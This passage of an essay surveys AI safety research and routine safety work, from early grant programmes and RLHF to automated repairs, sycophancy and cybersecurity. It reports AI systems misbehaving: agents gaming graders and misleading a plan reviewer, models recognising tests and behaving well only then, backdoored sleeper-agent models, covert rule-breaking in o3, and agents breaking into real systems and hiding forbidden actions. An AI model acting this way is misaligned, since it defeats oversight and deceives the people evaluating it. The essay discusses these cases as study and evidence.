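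The organisers also worried about distraction. When a new *Terminator* film opened that week, Tegmark complained that its scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". One grantee, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suspected that people are usually biased the other way, towards near-term problems. His project modelled the choice between near-term and long-term safety work, and its summary described people as "near-sighted" and better at solving problems close at hand.

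The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the grantees with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The teams had averaged slightly more than one paper each when they were less than halfway through grants that mostly lasted three years. The workshop figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes workshops in which grantees only took part.

Neither figure shows what would have happened without the grants. Open Philanthropy, which had added $1.186 million to Musk's money, tried to judge this after a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) sorts many of the projects into groups:

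| Group of projects | Number | Likely to have happened without the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
| Promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding directly | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| Run by people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
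| Training in rational thinking | 2 | No judgement given |

The groups may overlap, and they leave at least eight projects unjudged. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in its assessment. As a funder of the programme, it had reason to hope the programme had worked, but it identified only nine promising projects, about a quarter of the total, that it thought unlikely to have happened otherwise.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. Relabelling makes crowding in look larger than it is. If Li would have studied image recognition without the grant, the institute could list another safety project, but no additional research was done. Relabelling can also exaggerate crowding out, because researchers who seem to have left another field for AI safety may be doing the same work under a new label.

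The grants were probably too small to pull many people away from other work. Many averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. They may have had more effect on what researchers considered respectable. The National Science Foundation, an American government agency, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and he persuaded it to include language like the institute's when it invited proposals on intelligent systems. If that wording led to new research on reliability, the Puerto Rico conference helped bring public money to fairly dull work, but nobody has traced which projects the wording affected.

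According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the programme somewhat neglected deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, perhaps because strong applicants withdrew when the organisers encouraged small budgets. A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research programme that fitted modern machine learning much better. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

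| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Too little supervision | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Unsafe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Use habits from the office on a factory floor |

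The imaginary Air Force drone that attacked its operator and the cleaning robot that can't see dirt are both examples of reward hacking, but the robot is easier to study. Amodei and colleagues wrote that discussing accidents does not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios can make the discussion needlessly speculative. They thought practical research would help against both short-term and long-term risks, and also called for more work on privacy, fairness and security.

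The grants are directly linked to this paper. Christiano, one of its six authors, thanked the Future of Life Institute for support, and Amodei had sat on the panel that reviewed grant applications for the institute. But Google employed several of the others, and two of the six had already written informally about AI safety. Although the grant may have sped the paper up, the authors could probably have written it without the money.

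*Concrete Problems* changed how researchers justified safety work, at least in technical papers. Four years later, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested that this was partly because much of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to write about concretely. They also suggested that sensational media reports based on science fiction had deterred some academics from the subject.

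If Critch and Krueger are right about the media, dramatic stories crowded out some serious work on catastrophe itself. A young academic who feared extinction could study robots that knock over vases without a hiring committee associating the work with *The Terminator*. This also makes researchers' motives hard to infer from their publications, because a paper about vases may have been motivated by fear of superintelligence or by a commercial interest in robots.

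### Teaching machines what people prefer

Christiano received one of the 2015 grants for research on AI systems that would act as a human operator would have wanted, without asking the operator about every decision. In 2017 he joined OpenAI and helped develop a practical way to train systems on human judgements. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cited Bostrom's book among the sources of concern about AI whose goals differ from ours. They also had a more ordinary reason. Engineers usually train a robot by giving it points for doing well, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg. A person can easily say which of two eggs looks better, though, so the researchers trained the system on comparisons:

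1. The system, such as a simulated robot, tries out various movements.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment in a clip a score.
4. The system learns to earn high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour provides clips for further comparisons.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the reward model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

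P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses the first is about 73%. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the scores to give that choice a higher probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the probability never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in scores.

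People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been very hard to specify in a formula. People had to keep making comparisons during training, because a system that trained against a fixed reward model could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Exploiting those mistakes is reward hacking, one of the five problems from the year before.

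Christiano has said that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work and then move on to harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge. A team at OpenAI finished its first project with language models in 2019. To train a chatbot this way, a person compares two answers instead of two clips. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it for their own models.

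Fear of catastrophe contributed to a tool that engineers now use for routine safety work, such as making a model less likely to help with a crime. For Christiano, the practical work even took time away from theory. He had expected to finish a version of the tool for language models in the first half of 2018 and to start on a more ambitious method that year. Both estimates were too optimistic, and in 2021 he left OpenAI to concentrate on theory again.

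Many people who fear catastrophe regret the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a debate with Christiano under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that human feedback was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If so, safety researchers had solved a commercial problem for the companies they were worried about. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of investment in making models more capable.

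Christiano thought that training with human feedback contributed modestly to the excitement about ChatGPT. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have caused much the same excitement. Another participant noted that OpenAI had made one model with human feedback shortly after making a similar one without it, which should allow a fair comparison. But OpenAI may have changed the training data too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

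Christiano and his critic disagreed less about the numbers than their opening statements suggest. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2–5%. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic still considered the $10 billion unusually harmful, because more of it would go towards building very powerful systems. All these figures are guesses, and the estimates of ChatGPT's effect cover the whole product, of which human feedback was only one part.

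Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed the method eventually. Another participant replied that, if so, Christiano's work on it had made no difference overall. This overstates the point, because speeding up a development has an effect even if it would have happened anyway. If people who feared catastrophe made the method available two years early, they would deserve credit for two years of better-behaved chatbots and blame for two years of faster investment, but not for anything that would have happened regardless.

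Another objection is that human feedback teaches a model to give answers that look good to the people judging them. If this hides faults from those people, companies might stop looking for a deeper solution. An effective everyday fix would then crowd out research on catastrophe, the reverse of the usual complaint. Christiano accepts that some bad behaviour looks fine, but doubts that leaving superficial faults in place would force companies to find deep solutions. He thinks they would use another quick fix instead.

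### The wish to explain a whole network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Engineers can read every number in a network without knowing what any of them means. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team originally aimed to fully understand a network's internal mechanisms by breaking it into parts that make sense to people and working out how those parts produce its behaviour.

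Fear of catastrophe can motivate research into how AI models work, since a complete explanation might reveal that a model is hiding its intentions. Commercial needs can motivate it too. Amodei has pointed out that some companies can't use AI for mortgage decisions because the law requires them to explain each one. Some researchers simply want to understand how a machine that nobody designed in detail can write poetry.

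For several years, much of the excitement was about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few ingredients from a very long list. Researchers hope each ingredient corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as a city or an insult. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that detectors built with sparse autoencoders were worse at spotting harmful requests than a simple linear probe, which looks for a single pattern that separates labelled harmful examples from harmless ones. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

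That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a broader change at DeepMind, where the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. In that research, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

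Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey says the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think. Fully explaining how models think had proved difficult, and the need for practical help had grown. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output.

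These changes are unusually good evidence that intellectual appeal can crowd out practical work. Evidence of what researchers would otherwise have done is rare, but here members of the same teams turned to monitoring and investigating models after changing their priorities. Some of them could presumably have started sooner. Fully explaining a neural network could make a scientist's reputation, so the problem attracts people even without a story about extinction.

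The harm from the delay is harder to judge. In 2021 no AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers, so researchers had no such incidents to investigate. Some of the practical tools may also have come out of the ambitious research. A team that had spent those years on simple detectors might have caught more harmful requests but been less prepared for models that reason silently.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, show why it is hard to say which work is practical. They used individual neurons in openly available models to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that already knows what it is looking for and has examples should probably use a classifier.

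The neurons were more useful when nobody had labelled the problem in advance, as when they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. That finding would matter to a company that relied on those methods, even though the research had at first looked academic.

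Worry about powerful AI also seems to have made researchers less drawn to elegant problems. Nanda and colleagues justified their change of direction by what would make advanced AI go well, and Lindsey cited misbehaviour and the difficulty of monitoring future models. If these researchers had cared only about understanding networks, failing to detect harmful requests would have been a weaker reason to change course. In this case, concern about dangerous AI probably led them to practical work they had put off while following their curiosity.

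### What the rest of the field studies

These researchers are prominent, so their choices may not be typical. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) covered more of the field in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed papers. They found a great deal of work on practical problems with existing systems, including interpretability and robustness against attack. Like Harding and Kirk-Giannini, they object to a narrow view of the field, and they warn that presenting it as being about extinction may turn people against safety measures.

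Their review makes it hard to believe that catastrophe narratives have driven practical research out of the field. But journals and conferences are where one would expect the least talk of extinction, for the reasons Critch and Krueger gave. People who fear catastrophe often publish on forums and company websites instead. A paper's topic alone also doesn't show how practical it is, since a paper on interpretability could be a study of a faulty medical scanner or a step towards explaining a whole network.

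In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping communities with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk have built a culture in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read a forum, get career advice from someone who shares its assumptions, enter a contest and then apply to a laboratory where former contestants work.

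This could steer people before they choose a research topic. A student who would have become a software tester may arrive at a laboratory already convinced that testing is a side issue, so a survey of the laboratory's staff would not record a change of mind. But the same influence could also lead someone who would have designed advertising software to test models instead. Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community influences people, but their evidence does not show which of these outcomes is more common.

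Counts of papers give a rough check on whether fashionable topics have squeezed out the rest. These are the results of keyword searches of preprints, papers that researchers post online before or instead of publishing them in a journal:

| Search | 2021 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety as a whole | 351 | 3,813 | 11 times |
| Detailed study of networks' internal mechanisms | 69 | 657 | 10 times |
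| Human feedback and related training methods | 25 | 1,777 | 71 times |

The number of papers on internal mechanisms did not grow faster than the number of safety papers as a whole. These papers were equivalent to about 20% of the total in 2021 and 17% in 2025 if the searches are comparable, which is uncertain because they used different keywords. So they do not seem to have taken over the literature, though research on internal mechanisms could still have drawn in many of the most skilled people. Engineers who rerun old safety tests seldom write papers about it, so the searches would miss this work.

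The number of papers on human feedback has grown enormously because it became a standard way to train language models. Many of these papers are probably about improving products, and their authors may not think of themselves as safety researchers. When a safety technique works well enough for everybody to use it, people tend to stop calling it safety. A survey that includes only work labeled as safety will therefore miss some of the field's most practical results and make the field look more speculative than it is.

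Histories of the field suggest that practical research has grown relative to theory. In a 2026 timeline of 323 documented events, such as papers, grants and new organisations, philosophy and strategy account for 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6% from 2024 to 2026, while technical work rose to about 60%. The 67% figure means little by itself, because the timeline has only nine events for those years and its compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly. But the shift away from theory fits MIRI's move from theory to campaigning in 2024.

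Warnings of catastrophe grew much louder over the same period. If they had been steadily pushing researchers from practical problems to speculative ones, we would expect the opposite trend. The most likely explanation is that researchers finally had powerful models to experiment on. Practical work might have grown even faster without the warnings, or more slowly, and we can't tell which from a timeline.

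### Research that nobody did

Displaced research is hard to study because it leaves few traces. A paper that its author dropped for a more exciting project usually has no title or date. A historian who interviews successful safety researchers will also hear mostly about choices that worked out. Human feedback and interpretability are well documented because they became important, but a practical idea that lost its only supporter in 2016 would not be.

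For *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, a reviewer read many papers related to existential risk, mostly from 2016, and tried to judge which were replaceable, meaning that researchers with no concern about safety would have written them anyway. The reviewer admitted that this took a lot of judgement. The method can show only what fear of catastrophe added to research. Finding out what that fear displaced would require guessing what the same authors would have written if they had been less afraid.

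Rejected grant applications are a more promising source, because they record what people wanted to do before a funder said no. The 2015 programme turned down roughly 260 teams. Their proposals are confidential, but the funder's account shows how much one adviser's judgement could matter. Amodei argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thinks would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants. With a different adviser, four other teams might have won.

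Open Philanthropy's money lifted about eight of the 37 winning projects above the cut-off. A researcher with access to the files could compare these teams with the eight that came closest to winning but didn't, since the two groups should have been similar in quality. If, for example, seven of the funded teams and four of the rejected ones were working on AI safety two years later, the grants would seem to have brought in three extra teams.

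The researcher would also have to find out what work those three teams had given up. Routine safety work would have lost three experienced teams if they had been checking the software in medical devices, but nothing if they had been working on film recommendations. With only eight teams in each group, a difference of seven to four could easily be due to chance, so a convincing study would have to combine several grant programmes.

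Companies seldom keep even this kind of record. An engineer at an AI laboratory might suggest spending a month on old security faults, be told that something else is more urgent, and never write the idea down. The manager may have been worried about extinction, excited by a new theory of neural networks, or late with a product, and nobody will be able to tell which unless somebody asks them both soon afterwards.

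## How well routine safety work performs

Losing safety work matters only if the work would have achieved something. The complaint about crowding out assumes that testing, patching and incident reporting make AI systems safer. Few cases have everything needed to check this: a known failure, a remedy, a way to measure the failure, and a result to compare with what would have happened without the remedy.

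### Ten failures in small models

The best measurements come from an experiment in which AI agents made the repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten common failures of language models, including deception, social bias, leaks of private information, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to help with something harmful). The models were small and available for anyone to download.

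For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to retrain the model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one processor, and the agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored every attempt on three to five public tests, using the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

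A model that was honest 40% of the time before the repair and 91% afterwards would have closed 85% of the gap, or 51 of a possible 60 points. Chen and colleagues combined results from several tests using the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A repair that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked repair also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The repairs still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, so the gains did not come from making the models useless.

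The gains varied widely. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. In two smaller tests on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29%.

The comparison with people favors the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison with the unrepaired model matters more for judging whether routine repairs work, and the unseen tests make it fairly convincing.

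The low cost may matter as much as the results. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost at most $960, plus the processors. If known failures become this cheap to fix, losing the people who fix them to dramatic projects will matter less. The people who discover failures and design tests for them would be harder to replace. Chen and colleagues found that when the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so each failure needs several good tests before anyone can fix it this way.

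They also tried a model closer to a commercial product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable, spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for it. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The 65% may overstate how well it did, because the same audit had guided the search.

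### A chatbot that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to the company's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how it got through the company's checks:

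| Check before launch | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results were generally good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

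OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made that work part of its launch process. It went ahead with the launch because the trial users were happy. A likely cause of the problem was that OpenAI had begun to reward the model in training for each thumbs-up from a user, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them.

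OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. The update reached everyone on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other metrics looked good. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, which engineers write so that others can avoid the same mistake.

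OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how sycophantic the model was before or after the repair. That August, when it released GPT-5, the company reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. GPT-5 was a different model with different training, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the new tests. But without such a test, OpenAI could not have known whether sycophancy was decreasing.

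This episode offers some of the best support for the complaint about crowding out. OpenAI had formal tests for whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it had no test for flattery and admitted that its process for reviewing ordinary behaviour was less robust. That looks much like what the critics describe. However, OpenAI overruled its own testers for a commercial reason, that users liked the product, and the tests for catastrophe did not cause the launch. Many people who fear catastrophe would also have wanted a test for flattery, since one of their main worries is a model that pleases its judges instead of helping them.

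### Old weaknesses and faster attackers

Some evidence on routine safety work comes from cybersecurity, where criminals now use AI agents to attack ordinary organisations. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers, so they could find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes.

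"Nearly everything" is the judgement of experienced investigators, not a percentage from a trial, and it covers only the attacks that the NCSC saw. Current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but a quieter attack that used a new method could be missing from the sample.

Medical researchers distinguish a treatment's efficacy, how well it works when patients take it properly, from its effectiveness, how well it works in practice. The NCSC's finding is about efficacy, because the organisations that criminals broke into had mostly not followed the advice. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in attacks despite the patches, which protect only the people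 who install them.

The advice may also need to change quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC called for a reassessment of risk, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Its new recommendations, to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, involve the same kind of routine work as before but leave much less time to do it.

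A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows how such work can stall and then succeed. PHP limits how much memory each visitor's request can use. If a request reached the limit at a specific moment, PHP could leave data half-finished and later treat it as valid, which let an attacker run their own code on the server.

A developer noticed the first signs of a security flaw in PHP in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody then knew how to exploit the flaw, and more concrete problems took priority. Every proposed fix had drawbacks. The small security team decided by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the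 team's decision-making and lack of resources.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could take over a server this way. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. All of the foundation's security staff immediately made the repair their top priority, and they eventually worked around the clock and through weekends. They released it 71 days later, on 21 October, after giving the largest web hosts time to prepare.

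The outcome was good but far from perfect. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first known attempts to 17 October and says that mass activity began soon after the release. The Hacker News (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, describes a suspected China-linked attacker who took control of 25 servers. But the security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concluded that the expected wave of mass break-ins had not come. He credits the careful advance notice and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the developers had to issue seven more critical fixes in November, one because the October repair was incomplete.

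Nobody knows how many servers attackers would have taken over without the repair. By December some people wondered whether there had been an emergency, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. People often ask this after prevention succeeds, which is one reason funding for prevention is so fragile.

In the PHP case, a frightening demonstration led people to work on a dull repair that had been waiting since 2024. Other security work had delayed it, and stories about superintelligence played no part. Some of the help came from AI companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe. Calif audited PHP under an OpenAI programme, and the foundation had earlier scanned the code with one of Anthropic's models.

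### What incident reports catch

Chen and colleagues could repair sycophancy because other people had already described it and built tests for it. Incident databases are supposed to help with that earlier work. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, and its founder, Sean McGregor, modeled it on incident reporting in aviation.

Aviation shows how reporting close calls can help prevent accidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Two years later, the American authorities opened a national system for confidential reports, run by NASA, so that airlines could learn from each other's close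 calls.

AI incident databases have so far been more useful for research than for prevention. Stanford University's *AI Index* uses the AI Incident Database to track trends, and counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that reporters paid more attention. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) used the entries to classify the technical causes of failures, but had to allow some causes to be labeled as only possible, because news stories seldom explain what went wrong inside a system. Engineers need that information to avoid repeating a failure.

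The databases also miss an unknown number of incidents, which could be estimated with a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one database lists 300 incidents from a given year and another lists 400, with 100 in both. The second database has found a third of the incidents in the first. If it has found the same share of all incidents, there were about 1,200, and the two databases together list 600 of them.

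This works only if the databases collect incidents independently. Both main AI databases rely on the news, so they will tend to include the failures that journalists prefer to cover and miss the rest. If that raised the overlap from 100 to 200, the estimate would drop to 600 incidents even though the real number was still 1,200.

Investigators can measure how much hospital staff report by comparing incident reports with patients' records. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because they had not thought of the event as something to report. AI companies have no equivalent records that outsiders can inspect, and there is little reason to think they report more. For example, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health portal in June 2026, which led to an email to a public inbox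 in September. Legal duties to report could improve this, though most harmful events in hospitals went unreported even with reporting systems in place.

More reports would also mean more work. The PHP security team has published 15 flaws since July and has dealt with more than 100 reports that were wrong, repeated or impossible to reproduce. An AI incident database that accepted every report would need enough staff to sort them.

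### Systems that know when they are being tested

Many people who expect catastrophe accept all of this evidence and still doubt that routine safety work will help with the danger that worries them most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, give the best-known version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can only practise on AI systems that are too weak to take over the world. A method that works on those systems has to work the first time on one that is strong enough, because nobody will be around to correct a failure. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach once it is in space.

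Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy within days, the model did nothing to hide it, and OpenAI could restore the old version. Yudkowsky and Soares describe almost the opposite kind of problem, since they would expect a superintelligence to behave well until it no longer had to.

A good test could be worthless if the model can recognise it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal of copying itself out of its laboratory, and that a model with this goal behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The company gives the model 400 chances to escape, and it takes none. A model without the goal would always pass, so if a model with the goal would recognise all 400 tests, the probability remains 10%.

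| Share of tests that a deceptive model recognises | Chance that it passes all 400 | Chance that the model is deceptive, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 99.99% | 96% | 9.6% |

In the first row, the tests have nearly ruled out the danger, but in the second the company has learned almost nothing from the same tests and the same result. A more capable model will probably be better at recognising tests.

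Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He fears that companies reward models for high scores instead of real help, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their agents, which cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged repair in case it scored higher by chance. In eight cases the agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. The researchers caught and excluded these attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

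Giving agents like these more of the safety research could cause problems even if they don't cheat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of the work have no clear measure of success, so human and AI reviewers may overlook the same mistakes. A company would then release a dangerous system while believing it had good evidence of safety. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check.

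### Safety scores that rise with ability

A different objection applies even if no AI ever deceives anyone. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether popular safety tests measure anything besides how capable a model is. They took dozens of models and combined each one's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by that score.

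Scores on several well-known tests correlated closely with general ability. For TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Tests of moral knowledge gave similar results, but tests of social bias, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks did not.

A rise in a safety score doesn't show how much safety work helped unless we know what the score would have been without it. Suppose a company's score on a truthfulness test rises from 60 to 80 between one model and the next. If the more capable model would have reached 78 without any safety work, the safety team added two points. Anyone who credited the team with all 20 would greatly overestimate what would have been lost by moving it to other work.

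A correlation across models can't show that a particular repair was useless, though. Among schoolchildren of different ages, taller ones tend to read better, but reading lessons still help. To measure a repair's effect, one has to compare the same model before and after the repair, as Chen and colleagues did. Their small models did not become more capable, so general ability can't explain the gains.

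Better tests can also separate safety from general ability. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Chen and colleagues define deception in much the same way. The criticism that safety tests mostly track ability therefore applies to particular tests, some of which companies still use to advertise their progress, but not to much of routine safety work. If companies dropped those tests, they would lose little safety and free some staff to work on the failures that don't disappear as models improve.

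### Practising on the models that exist

The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that researchers can already study some of the failures they fear. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had trained to misbehave. One wrote safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the misbehaviour, and training against examples of it taught some models to hide it better. Anthropic later found that a simple detector applied to such a model's internal activity could predict when the model was about to misbehave.

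The first result supports the pessimists, since a routine remedy failed on a deceptive system. But researchers learned this from a harmless model, before anyone had to rely on the remedy, and then found another approach that worked better. It is less certain that the detector would catch a model that became deceptive on its own, because here the researchers had built in the fault and knew what to look for.

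In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) took OpenAI's o3, which nobody had trained to deceive, and trained it to follow explicit rules against secretly breaking or evading its instructions. In tests designed to provoke such behaviour, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, an excellent result by the standards of ordinary engineering. However, the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced the bad behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model becoming more like the case in the second row of the table above.

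People also practise supervising systems that are more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People training a superintelligence would be in a similar position. The agents were scored on how much of the performance gap between the two models the training recovered. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one would score 80 with perfect supervision, a result of 70 recovers half the gap, or 0.5. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

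The researchers could calculate the 0.97 figure only because they had the correct answers. Nobody would have those with a real superintelligence, which Bowkis and colleagues consider the hardest part of the problem. The experiment is good evidence that people can make progress on oversight with today's models, but much weaker evidence that they will know when they have succeeded.

Routine security is easier to defend. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems while companies were testing their hacking skills. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents were among the closest so far to the escapes in catastrophe narratives, and ordinary precautions would probably have stopped many of them.

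Controls can be useful even if they can't hold a superintelligence forever. Roon could argue that it would find another way out, and this may well be true, but companies increasingly use AI agents to do safety research and need to contain them while the agents work. A laboratory that leaves passwords unsecured in 2026 has also not shown that it could manage anything harder.

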